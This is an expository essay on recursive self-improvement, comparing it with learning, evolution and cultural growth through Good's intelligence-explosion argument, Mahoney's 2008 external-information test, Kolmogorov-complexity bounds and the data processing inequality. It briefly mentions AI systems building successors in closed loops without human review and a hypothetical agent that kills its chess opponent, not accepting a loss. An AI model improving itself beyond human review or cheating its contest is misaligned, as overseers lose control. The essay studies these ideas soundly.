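# Recursive self-improvement versus ordinary learning, evolution and cultural development: where the line falls and why it matters

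## What does recursive self-improvement mean, and what is it being compared with?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system improves itself, including its ability to make further improvements. The term comes from artificial intelligence, where it usually refers to AI systems that design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. For decades the idea was only a prediction, but it now matters in practice because AI companies use their current models for much of the work of building the next ones.

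People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) is anything new. Children learn how to learn, species evolve, societies accumulate knowledge, and economies spend part of what they produce on producing more. Each of these can be described as a process that improves its own ability to improve. If they all count as RSI, then RSI is as old as life and AI is only the latest case. Excluding them requires a criterion that separates them from RSI. In 2008, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed one based on whether the process takes in information from outside.

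### Good's argument

Irving John Good was a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. The argument from there is short:

1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer of machines than any person.
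3. People designed the first such machine. It can design something better than the best that people can design, which means something better than itself.
4. The new machine stands where the old one stood, and the step repeats.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The third step is only implicit in Good's text. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010), which is still the most careful reconstruction. Good also wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, and most quotations stop there. The full sentence, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

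In Good's idea, one machine builds another, so no program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accordingly treats the idea as a feedback process in technology that could run through a mixture of AI agents, people, automated tests and computing hardware.

Chalmers also identified the premise on which the argument depends. Call the original designers AI₀ and the first machine more intelligent than them AI₁, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between them. Each machine AIₙ then creates a successor, AIₙ₊₁, that is more intelligent by at least δ. The chain continues only if more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers named this the proportionality thesis, and it might be false. If a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, every generation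 is still more intelligent than the last, but intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. The thesis would also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems are not especially good designers.

Economists who have since modelled the process do not share Good's certainty that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that there may be no explosion if each new idea is harder to find than the one before, or if the loop stalls for lack of another input, such as computing power or data.

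### Yampolskiy's three grades

Good's machine improves on its maker at every step. Plenty of software changes itself less dramatically, and Yampolskiy (2015) sorted it into three grades in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

The lowest grade is self-modification that brings no improvement. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code each time they spread so that detection software will not recognise them, but they still do exactly what they did before. In its wider sense, "self-modification" covers any change a system makes to itself, better or not, and the two higher grades involve it too.

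Yampolskiy's main example of self-improvement is the genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and breeds new candidates from the best. Performance rises, often steeply at first, then slows as the easy gains run out. The program improves the candidates, but typically doesn't change the scoring and breeding method its programmer wrote.

Only the top grade is recursive, meaning that the system "gets better at getting better" and each version should be better than the original at producing its successor. Yampolskiy reserved this grade for systems that could replace their basic method with a different one several times, and in 2015 he knew of no working example. Adding resources does not qualify. A program that buys more memory may run faster without getting better at improving itself, though inventing a faster kind of memory might qualify.

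A process can improve itself and then stop, so applying a process to itself is not enough to make it recursive. Yampolskiy illustrates this with an optimiser, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If the optimiser is run on its own source code, the first pass might make it 20% faster, the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. These percentages are invented, but the pattern is real. The optimiser changes how quickly a program runs, not what it does, so its faster version applies the same techniques as the slower one, only sooner. Later passes find a few improvements that earlier passes made possible, and then the techniques have nothing left to work on.

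The word "self" is also somewhat awkward. Yampolskiy asked what it is that has improved if each generation replaces most of the code. He suggested, half-seriously, letting RSI stand for "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid the philosophical question. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still asks what precisely the "self" is.

### The processes on the other side

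In machine learning, engineers write a learning algorithm instead of programming a skill directly. The algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a reward. Large language models get most of their abilities this way, by learning to predict how text continues in vast collections of books, web pages and source code.

Education gives a learner in a few years knowledge that took other people centuries to discover. It has been linked to AI from the beginning, because Turing suggested in 1950 that the practical way to create an adult machine mind was to program a child's mind and educate it. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) estimated from Turing's figures that the teaching would take less than 1% of the labour of programming the adult mind directly.

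Biological evolution produces complex abilities over many generations without a teacher or a plan. Organisms reproduce with small inherited differences, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Chalmers allowed that this might count as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but he set it aside because his argument used "creation" to mean something more direct.

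Cumulative culture is the build-up of knowledge and skills over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Writing, printing and digital networks speed it up by preserving results and sparing people from repeating each other's work. People disagree about whether to call it recursive. A wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early writing on RSI appeared, classes human progress as non-recursive self-improvement, on the grounds that human brains are the same as they were fifty thousand years ago. Hall looked at the scientific community as a whole and saw positive feedback and no evident upper limit.

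Economic growth is a sustained rise in what an economy produces. People invest part of each year's output in machines, training and research. These raise the output of later years, and people invest part of that output in turn.

### Some vocabulary

Comparing processes this unlike each other takes a few exact terms, most of them from computer science.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a prize is equally likely to be behind any of eight doors, learning which one gives you three bits, because halving eight doors three times leaves one.

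A goal function is a rule that scores each output or design, so that "better" has a definite meaning. A program that plans delivery routes could be scored on total driving time, where lower is better. Yampolskiy's genetic algorithms have a goal function called a fitness function. General intelligence is harder to score because a change that helps in one area may do damage in another, leaving it unclear whether the new version is an improvement.

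A verifier is whatever checks whether a result or a successor is better: a proof checker, the rules of a game, a set of test questions. The goal function fixes what counts as success and the verifier finds out whether it has happened, and the second can be much harder to come by than the first. "Keeps patients alive for twenty years" is a perfectly clear goal for a drug, and checking it takes twenty years. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, build the same dependence into their definition of self-improvement, where "better" always means better according to some evaluator. (They keep the word "verifier" for checkers that come with guarantees and call the rest "judges"; the broader sense is handier when the subject includes evolution and schools.)

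A closed system receives no input after it starts, though it may go on computing. For example, a computer with no network, keyboard or sensors that keeps printing the digits of π will eventually print digits that nobody has ever seen. A closed system is different from what Chen and colleagues call a closed loop, in which an AI system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review. A closed loop may still draw on the internet or on laboratory measurements.

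The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed computer, however long the program takes to run. A string of a million characters that alternates between 0 and 1 has very low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses is just as long, but its complexity is almost certainly about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record is likely to reproduce it.

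Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A chess endgame table lists the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. It can be enormous, but a short program containing the rules of chess could generate all of it, given enough time, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses a separate measure, computational depth, for the work needed to produce such objects. An object can have low complexity and high depth, and people who argue about whether a machine has made something "new" often have different measures in mind.

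### How published definitions differ

In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (June 2026), the economist Tom Cunningham collected definitions of RSI and related terms, such as "intelligence explosion" and "singularity", from more than two dozen publications. He found that most of the terms had been used only by the people who coined them. Even the shared terms have different meanings in different publications.

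Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ over who makes the improvements. In 2007, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a system that improves itself because it "understands its own behavior and is able to make changes to itself". A 2026 definition from the AI company Anthropic also leaves people out, but requires the system to develop its successor. Jack Clark, who co-wrote that definition, has separately described a "prosaic" version in which AI laboratories become more productive at a compounding rate and people can still work in them.

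Definitions differ just as much on what improves. In Omohundro's, it is a single system. Other writers mean only the algorithms, running on a fixed stock of computers. Some definitions of a singularity don't refer to machines' abilities at all. The economist William Nordhaus, for example, set the threshold at world economic growth of 20% a year.

Definitions also differ on whether the gains must compound. A system that designed one successor without help, and took just as long to design the next, would meet Anthropic's wording but not Sunehag's criterion, which requires each successor to be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed. Some of the economists in the collection go further and require growth that keeps accelerating, in the extreme case to infinite output in finite time.

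Everyone agrees that recursive self-improvement (RSI) involves feedback from what AI models can do to how fast the models improve, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI and employs Cunningham. Some writers count any such feedback as RSI. Cunningham and colleagues remark that a definition this loose, which requires only that a technology contribute to its own improvement, would fit "almost any technology since the dawn of humanity". They stopped using RSI as a technical term and measured the strength of the feedback instead.

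*Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, makes a harsher criticism, that RSI sounds technical but has no definition. It also objects that nobody explains how a system would work out which changes to make. These criticisms are fair to much popular usage. They are less fair to Yampolskiy and Sunehag, who each state different conditions that an actual system could fail to meet.

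None of the definitions in Cunningham's collection depends on where the information for the improvement comes from. The German magazine Der Spiegel (2026) came close to making that the dividing line when it explained RSI, writing that AI models have until now improved only with external input such as training data. Mahoney had based a test on the same idea eighteen years earlier.

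## What is the external-information test, and where did it come from?

Mahoney, who is best known for work on data compression, set out the test on 16 September 2008 in a message to SL4, an email list for people interested in superhuman AI. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, quoted the message in full a few weeks later. In it Mahoney listed five things he might consider self-improvement:

- accumulating knowledge about how to accumulate and use knowledge better
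- books on how to write books
- software that helps people write software
- computers that help people design faster computers
- genetically engineering humans for larger brains

He also listed five things he would not consider RSI: machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture, and economic development. He wrote that RSI differs from these because it "does not make use of external information not available at the start". He added in the next sentence that whoever carries out the improvement must know the goal, be able to compute it, and be able to check whether they or their offspring are getting closer to it.

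### Two conditions

Those two sentences state separate conditions, and a process can meet either one alone, although Mahoney joined them with "specifically", as if the second only spelled out the first. A program that runs on a sealed computer and changes itself at random takes in nothing from outside, but it has no goal and no way to distinguish good changes from bad ones. A chess program that is given the rules and keeps only new versions of itself that beat the old ones has both a goal and a test, but if it also downloads grandmasters' games, it is using external information.

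Most of Mahoney's reasons for his exclusions concern the second condition. A teacher has different goals from a student. Evolution has the "goal" (his quotation marks) of competitive fitness, while the organisms want to eat, have sex and not die. An economy has the "goal" of a complex organisation that can support a large population, while the people in it want money. These differences don't explain why machine learning is on the list. A learning program often has a built-in goal function and computes its own score, so it must be excluded by the first condition, because its examples come from outside. A student who chose the subject, knew what mastery looked like and marked her own exercises would likewise meet the second condition but fail the first, because she would still be learning from books that other people wrote.

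Mahoney did not check his positive examples against the conditions, and they do not do well.

| Mahoney's example | Does new information come in from outside? | Does the improver hold the goal and the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about accumulating knowledge | Usually, because people find out which methods work by trying them on the world | Yes, if they can say what "better" means |
| Books on how to write books | Yes, from other books and from readers | Partly, since readers judge the result too |
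| Software that helps write software | Yes, from users' requests and bug reports | The engineers do, but the software need not |
| Computers that help design faster computers | Yes, from measurements on real chips | Yes, because speed is easy to define and to time |
| Genetic engineering for larger brains | Yes, from biological experiments | For brain size, yes; for intelligence, doubtful |

None of the five clearly meets the first condition, though Mahoney wrote only that he "might" count them. Each produces something that helps to produce more things of the same kind, as a faster computer helps engineers design the next one. That may well be why he thought of them, but it is a different criterion from the one he then stated.

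### The question Mahoney started from

Both conditions go back to 15 June 2008, when Mahoney asked the list whether anyone had a model of RSI, meaning a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, ruled out genetic algorithms because they select among random changes using an external fitness function "not of the agent's choosing". He also ruled out simulations that give the agents information about how to improve: "They have to figure it out for themselves." The June wording is stricter than the September wording in one respect, because it required agents to choose their own measure of success rather than just know it. A program whose goal came from its programmer can pass the September version but arguably fails the June one.

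Mahoney was not a convinced believer in RSI, and he gave arguments for and against it. He estimated that the genetic information behind a human brain is about 10⁷ bits and that the brain can learn about 10⁹ bits of knowledge, so people should have enough capacity to understand their own code. But he also argued that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart". He asked why anyone should believe that humans are on the threshold of RSI if nobody could build a working model even with very simple agents.

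Stuart Armstrong, another member of the list, suggested a model in which artificially handicapped agents improve themselves. Mahoney replied on 20 June that by agents figuring things out, he had meant that the parent must have "sole authority" to judge the fitness of its children. Handicapped agents would qualify only if they could tell whether a child had lost the handicap. Even then, they could never surpass the original, unhandicapped design.

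Mahoney then tried to build a model of his own from problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, nobody knows a fast way to factor the product of two 1,000-digit primes on an ordinary computer, but multiplying the primes to check the answer is easy. Proofs that a machine can verify are similar, and so is chess, where the rules determine who has won. In his model, an agent makes a randomly modified copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser dies. After many rounds, the survivor should play very well.

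The changes here are as random as in a genetic algorithm. The supposed difference is that the two agents agree on the contest, but Mahoney recognized that they might not. For example, a randomly modified child could decide to kill its opponent after losing its queen. Even if both agents played honestly, the process would eventually stop, because chess has a finite number of positions and agents that had worked out perfect play could not get any better at it.

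A test that scales, such as factoring larger and larger numbers, would avoid that ceiling. Mahoney rejected this too, arguing that "there are no provably hard problems" and that people call a problem hard only because many others have failed to solve it. As stated, his first claim is too strong, because computer scientists have proved that some problems take exponential time. But nobody has proved this for problems whose answers are quick to check, which is the kind his model needs. Such a proof would settle the open question of P versus NP.

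Even a proof that a type of problem is hard would not be enough, because hard types include easy cases. For example, no fast general method is known for deciding whether some of the numbers in a set add up to zero, but the answer is obviously no for the whole numbers from 1 to a million. Someone therefore has to pick the hard cases. Mahoney thought that picking them takes as much intelligence as solving them, so the agents are getting help if an outsider does it.

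In his last variant, parent and child invent the problems themselves and play to the death. He thought this might be simple enough to try in software, and that the winner would on average be slightly more intelligent than the loser. He still expected it to fail, because random changes make most children worse than their parents and a single contest is too unreliable a measure of intelligence to make up for that.

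### The formal definition

By September Mahoney had moved from simulations to definitions. On the 14th he announced a "rather trivial" self-improving program and the draft of a paper. Yampolskiy reports the following definitions from a version of the paper dated 2010.

1. A goal is a function G that assigns a score, a real number, to every natural number. Any output of a program can be encoded as a natural number, so G can score anything a program prints.
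2. P(t) is the output of program P when it receives the number t as input and has t steps in which to run. If P has not finished by then, P(t) is 0.
3. P has goal G if, beyond some value of t, extra time never lowers the score and always raises it again sooner or later.
4. Q improves on P with respect to G if both have goal G and Q does better at it.
5. An improving sequence is an infinite series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each program improves on the one before.
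6. P₁ is an RSI program if Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i, and the series is an improving sequence. Since −1 cannot be a number of steps, it serves as an instruction to print the next program.

Yampolskiy's wording of the fourth definition contains two misprints. It requires P and Q to have "goal Q", which should be goal G. It also requires both that Q score higher than P at some time and that there be no such time, so no program could improve on another. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, also by Yampolskiy, contains the same two errors. Swapping P and Q in the final clause gives a coherent condition: there is a t with G(Q(t)) > G(P(t)), and no later t′ with G(P(t′)) > G(Q(t′)). Q scores higher than P at some time, and P never scores higher than Q after that. This is a reconstruction, and Mahoney may have meant something slightly weaker, for instance that P never takes the lead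 for good. Reddy's *Artificial Superintelligence* (2020) also draws on Mahoney's paper and prints the fifth and sixth definitions without errors, but it doesn't define "improves on".

A very small program is enough to satisfy all six. Let the score be the output itself, so that G(x) = x and bigger numbers are better. Program Pₙ contains a counter set to n and follows two instructions:

- Given a number of steps t, print t + n.
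- Given −1, print a copy of this program with the counter raised by one.

With t = 1,000, P₁ prints 1,001, P₂ prints 1,002, and the millionth program prints 1,001,000. Every program prints a larger number when it has more time, so each has the goal. Each also prints a number one larger than its predecessor's whenever t is long enough for both to finish the sum. P₁ therefore meets the definition of a recursively self-improving program.

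This is not what Good had in mind. The millionth program is no better at producing a successor than the first, so only the output has improved. The programs also fail the second of Mahoney's September conditions, because none of them evaluates G or tests its successor. They would print the same successors if the goal were to print small numbers. The formal definition enforces the first condition, because the programs receive only a number of steps or the signal −1, but it omits the second. G is a measure for whoever applies the definition, and it could even be a function that no program can compute.

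Reddy gives an example that meets both conditions. A program must find a large prime number within t steps. It changes its own source code, runs the changed versions for various values of t, and checks whether they find larger primes. It knows the goal, it can check whether a number is prime, and it needs no information except its own code. It cannot confirm that a new version is an improvement in the formal sense, because that depends on all later values of t and it can only try a few. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy lists among the obstacles to RSI, also rules out any general procedure that could decide such a question for every possible program.

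*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar sequence of programs, S₀, S₁, S₂, …, in which each does better than the last on a given utility function. Once the first program exists, the rest follow automatically. The paper's main conjecture is that the sequence can continue without people only if the first program can examine itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also included self-understanding in the definition he published in 2007, which is in Cunningham's collection. Mahoney's formal definition requires only that a program be able to print its successor.

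### Twenty bits after a million generations

The definition has a mathematical consequence that Mahoney proved in the same paper. Nobody needs the full text of Pₙ in order to reproduce it. It is enough to have P₁, run it on −1 to get P₂, run that on −1 to get P₃, and stop after n − 1 rounds. A short program that does this has to contain P₁, the number n, and a few lines for the loop. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then

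K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + a small overhead.

The logarithm is there because writing n in binary takes about log₂ n digits. The overhead covers the loop and a marker for where n ends. A million is a little less than 2²⁰, so complexity can grow by about 20 bits in a million generations, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. In a billion generations, it can grow by about 30 bits.

The proof does not depend on what the programs do, so it applies to highly capable ones as much as to the counter. Yampolskiy took it to mean that only a very limited gain in knowledge was possible in practice, though a limit on complexity does not necessarily limit capability. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) uses Kolmogorov complexity to reach a similar result for any architecture whose description, rules of change and starting condition are fixed. Connecting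 a finite number of such agents does not remove the limit.

People often confuse this bound with the stronger, false statement that a machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity (another name for Kolmogorov complexity). Mahoney had listed that statement in June as an argument against RSI. Peter de Blanc disproved it on the list on 22 June with the example of a machine that builds copies of itself and raises a model number by one on each copy. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, McCabe (2008) quoted and answered de Blanc's message.

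Suppose the first machine has a complexity of 1,000 bits. There are only finitely many programs of 1,000 bits or less, so only finitely many machines can have a complexity that low. But the machine and its descendants form an infinite series in which no two are the same, so some of them must have a complexity above 1,000 bits. The parent of the first such machine has a complexity of 1,000 bits or less, so it built a machine more complex than itself.

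McCabe accepted the example and supplied the correct theorem, that the complexity of an output cannot exceed the complexity of the program plus that of its input plus a small constant. A single generation can thus add a few bits, but these additions do not accumulate over generations, because the logarithmic bound covers the whole series. Complexity sometimes falls along the way, as machine number 1,000,000 is easier to describe than machine number 837,261.

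De Blanc's correction did not spread widely. Yampolskiy repeated the false statement seven years later in the same article as the logarithmic bound, although a bound on growth would be pointless if growth were impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a blog post written to refute a complexity argument against RSI, also accepts that a successor can be no more complex than its predecessor. This error does not affect the post's main point, which is only that a less complex program need not be worse.

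### Denis's objection

Denis objected to Mahoney's definition within a day, on 15 September, arguing that a program "rewriting itself" is an illusion because there is no real difference between a program and its data. The example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. A program that solves it keeps a list of the remaining moves in memory, and the list changes constantly. The program seems to rewrite itself only if the list is regarded as the program, because the instructions that produce the list never change.

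Real AI software also blurs the distinction. The LessWrong post *is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy* points out that many AI programs in languages such as Lisp and Prolog keep their goals and some of their algorithms in data structures. Such a program might be able to improve itself without rewriting any code.

The counter program shows why the objection is serious. It stores the number n in its own code and prints a new program each time. Another program could give the same answers by keeping n in memory and adding one to it on request, and nobody would call that program self-improving.

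Mahoney agreed that nobody can distinguish between code and data, and that his definitions made RSI no different from a simple program with a goal, meaning one whose output would score higher if it had more time. He then asked, "So how could RSI be defined in a meaningful way?" and answered with the two lists and the external-information test. The test was therefore meant to replace the formal definition. Denis had pointed towards it the day before, by remarking that a program that tries to improve its behaviour without using other people's data might be a good idea but is very different from one that rewrites itself.

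Mahoney ended the message by asking how to express the new idea as a formal property of Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer). Denis replied in October with a proposal based on time and memory. Solving a problem would mean finding the shortest program that gives the answer, converting it into one that can run on the available computer, and then running it. Self-improvement would mean finding ways to carry out these steps with less time or memory. Denis admitted that the first step is hopeless in general, and suggested making it manageable by adding knowledge about the sorts of problem that really occur. Such knowledge is external information unless the program had it at the start, so the original difficulty returns. The 2010 version of the paper, as Yampolskiy reports it, still defines RSI by the rule that each program prints the next.

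### What counts as the start, and as information

Without a formal version, the test depends on how one reads a few ordinary words, beginning with "start". A chess program might store ten thousand games on Monday and disconnect from the network that night. It uses external information if the process started on Sunday, but not if it started on Tuesday. Any learner can pass if we date the start after its last lesson. If we date the start early enough, no program passes, because a person had to write the first one. The formal definition does name a starting point, P₁, but P₁ could already contain an encyclopedia.

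The boundary of "outside" is just as unclear. Mahoney treated teacher and student as two agents with different goals, but if the classroom is a single system, the teacher's corrections come from inside it. While discussing whether a system could model itself, Yampolskiy mentioned a possible rule that any external memory a system can write to becomes part of the system. Under that rule, though, a public website would be part of any program that can edit it. McCabe thought the whole issue moot because the input to any real-world device is hugely complex anyway.

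Another question is what counts as "information". An improving system can receive at least three kinds of input from outside. A fact describes something about the world, such as the temperature at which a chip fails. A verdict indicates only how good an attempt was, such as pass or fail. A resource, such as electricity or memory, conveys nothing but lets the system do more.

Facts plainly count as external information. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, but verdicts add up over many generations. Suppose an outside examiner passes or fails every program in Mahoney's series, and each program uses the result in designing the next. Reproducing the millionth program would then require the record of verdicts as well as P₁ and n. That record can contain close to a million bits, compared with the 20 bits that a closed system could have gained. If verdicts do not count as information,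 the logarithmic bound no longer applies to every system that passes the external-information test.

Mahoney's second condition excludes verdicts from outside the system, because it requires the improver to do the testing. He admitted in June that this might not be achievable in practice, since events beyond the parent's control could destroy a child program. Verdicts the system works out for itself don't affect the bound. For example, if two stored programs play chess inside a sealed computer, the programs and the rules determine the result.

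Random changes, which the chess duel relies on, are harder to classify. Most computers produce "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value, and these add no information because anyone with the formula and value could compute them. Random bits from a physical source, such as electrical noise, do add information, and a program that stores enough of them will exceed the logarithmic bound. But those bits don't describe the world or measure the program's performance, so they are neither facts nor verdicts.

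The test seems to allow outside resources. Mahoney included more memory and faster processors among the upgrades he mentioned in June, and his formal definition gives each program t steps of computing time. It would therefore be reasonable to count facts, examples and verdicts as external information if the system could not have computed them from what it had at the start, and not to count resources. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a system can learn things while acquiring resources, such as the price of the electricity it buys.

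## Can a program that receives nothing from outside become more capable?

The external-information test is useful only if some process could pass it. In 2015 Yampolskiy listed as an open question whether recursive self-improvement could happen in an isolated system, and several people have argued that it could not. Their arguments concern the complexity of programs, the ability of whatever builds the successor, and the information a program has about the world. The first two fail. The third sets a limit, but a narrower one than people often suppose. A sealed program can become faster, draw new conclusions from the information it has and find better strategies, but it cannot learn facts that can't be derived from what it started with.

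### The complexity argument

A Twitter user, @atroyn, gave a clear version of this argument in 2023, and *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes most of it. In outline:

1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly from the available information.
2. Predicting more of the world more accurately means capturing more of its complexity. A more intelligent program must therefore have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a less intelligent one.
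3. To improve itself, a program would have to output a program more complex than itself.
4. No program can do that.

The last step is slightly wrong. De Blanc and McCabe worked out in 2008 that a program can print another program more complex than itself, but only slightly, and that the gains barely accumulate over generations.

The argument fails at step 2. One reader of the post compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other computes a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The parabola is more accurate and takes less space to write down. The post similarly argues that a short program could specify an ideal reasoner, while a bad reasoner can be enormously complex because a full description has to include all its mistakes.

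Another reader suggested that @atroyn was thinking only of programs that are already as short as possible for their level of accuracy. A more accurate program would then have to be at least as long. But people don't write software that way, and a program that starts out longer than necessary can improve while becoming simpler. Complexity does matter for a program that can eventually learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity, because such a program must be highly complex itself.

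Yudkowsky had answered an older form of the argument in 2008, in *Complexity and Intelligence*. It held that a closed system cannot increase its Kolmogorov complexity, so an AI can mature only by taking in a great deal of data through its senses. Yudkowsky accepted the premise but used an example to show how little it rules out. Suppose a program defines an artificial biology, evolves 10⁴⁴ organisms in it (one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth), makes them compete and prints the winner. The winner might be extraordinarily intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity would be no greater than that of the code for the tournament and its scoring, because that code is enough to reproduce it. If someone outside the program made a few million random changes to the simulation, the complexity would rise sharply, but there would be no reason to expect a better organism.

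People usually support the argument with the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No program can decide this for all programs, and one that decides it for every program up to a certain size must be roughly that complex itself. A system therefore seems to need more complexity to solve more problems, but added complexity would not necessarily enable it to solve them. As Yudkowsky remarked, taking in random bits would also increase your Kolmogorov complexity.

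Yudkowsky also asked what mathematics a system could learn by looking outside. With unlimited memory, a sealed system could list every sensory experience it might have within a given length of time, along with its reaction to each. If a brilliant proof appeared in the sky, the system could already have found it on that list. The only exception would be something like a light that flashed correct answers to the halting problem, if someone had built the system to trust it. This argument assumes unlimited memory and computing time, so it shows only what is possible in principle. A sealed laptop would run out of both long before it had listed one second of possible experience.

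The mathematician John von Neumann was more hopeful about machines that build machines. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he proposed a critical size below which automata can build only simpler automata, and above which each could build others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". This does not necessarily contradict the bound on Kolmogorov complexity, because von Neumann never defined complexity exactly. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, his informal standard was whether an object could do very difficult and involved things. A machine can surpass its builder by that standard while having almost the same Kolmogorov complexity.

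### Is the builder already as capable as its successor?

Mahoney argued in June 2008 that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be as intelligent as the one it produced. Yampolskiy turned this argument into a short proof. Suppose a program R₁ cannot solve some problem but then rewrites itself into a program that can. The rewriting could count as the first part of the solution, so R₁ was able to solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption.

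The proof depends on what "cannot solve" means. If it means that R₁ could not solve the problem after any number of rewrites, the conclusion is true but trivial, because R₁ will never do what it can never do. If it means that R₁ cannot solve the problem within an hour using its present code, there is no contradiction, because R₁ might spend a day rewriting itself, then solve the problem in a minute and a thousand more like it by the end of the following day.

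One could still insist that R₁ solved them all by building a successor that did. *Complexity and Intelligence* compares this with concluding that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". A single self-replicating strand of RNA in a tidal pool may have led to all life on Earth, but that life can do far more in a year than the strand could.

### The data processing inequality

In information theory, the mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X.

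Suppose a fair coin lands out of sight, and a witness reports the result correctly nine times out of ten. The result itself is worth one bit, and the report carries about 0.53 bits about it. A detective who has only the report then writes a summary. However clever the detective is, the summary cannot carry more than 0.53 bits about the coin. In general, if Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

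This is the data processing inequality. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, proved a version for individual strings, which says that computation on one string cannot increase its information about another by more than a constant. Levin illustrated this by writing, "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime".

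*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to a language model that trains on its own output. In round t, the model Pₜ generates training data Qₜ, and training on that data turns it into Pₜ₊₁. If X is the capability that the model is supposed to acquire, then

I(Pₜ₊₁;X) ≤ I(Pₜ,Qₜ;X) = I(Pₜ;X).

The equality holds because the model made the data from its own contents and random noise, so the data add no information about X. The model's information about X can therefore only stay the same or fall unless something else enters the loop, such as new data or a check against the true answers.

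Whether this matters depends on X. Tomorrow's weather is uncertain even to someone with unlimited computing power, so the inequality limits what a sealed model can know about it. The best move in a chess position, however, is determined by the rules. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that in Shannon's theory, anything that is not random contains no information. If X is the best move, both sides of the inequality are zero and stay zero while a program goes from beginner to champion, so the inequality holds but does not limit how well the program plays.

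"Closed" also has more than one meaning. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls a training loop "information-closed" if it has no new human data, no feedback from an environment and no fixed verifier independent of the model. By this definition, a sealed computer containing a language model and a proof checker is not information-closed, even though nothing enters it, because training the model does not change the checker.

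Training a model on its own judgements can go wrong without a fixed verifier. The same paper describes a model that judged other outputs and had to infer the criteria from the conversation. Researchers repeatedly trained this judge on its own earlier judgements. The outputs stayed the same, but its acceptance rate fell in every round until it rejected nearly all of them.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reach a similar conclusion but do not claim that self-improvement is impossible. A model that perfectly reproduces its predecessor's outputs is no better than its predecessor. If it copies them imperfectly, it changes, but nothing makes the change an improvement. They argue that a self-improving system needs a way to propose changes and test them against something other than its own current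 output. Proof checkers and executable specifications can provide such tests in formal subjects, and experiments can provide them in science.

### Factoring 10,403

The number 10,403 is the product of two primes, 101 and 103. For someone who already has the number, learning the primes adds no information in Shannon's sense, because no other pair is possible. It adds almost none in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can factor any number if it has enough time.

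Most people would still have to work to find them. The obvious method is to try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. Since 101 is the 26th prime, this takes 26 divisions.

There is also a shortcut for factoring 10,403. It equals 102² − 1, and a² − 1 always equals (a − 1)(a + 1), so the factors are 101 and 103. A sealed program that began with trial division could discover this shortcut from the rules of arithmetic and become better at factoring some numbers without receiving anything from outside. The shortcut works well only when the factors are close together, so the program would also have to work out when to use it.

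A commenter on *Contra Anton* made the same point with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. The versions of AlphaZero after one game and after 10²⁰ games have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because their source code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games. But only the second version can already play Go well.

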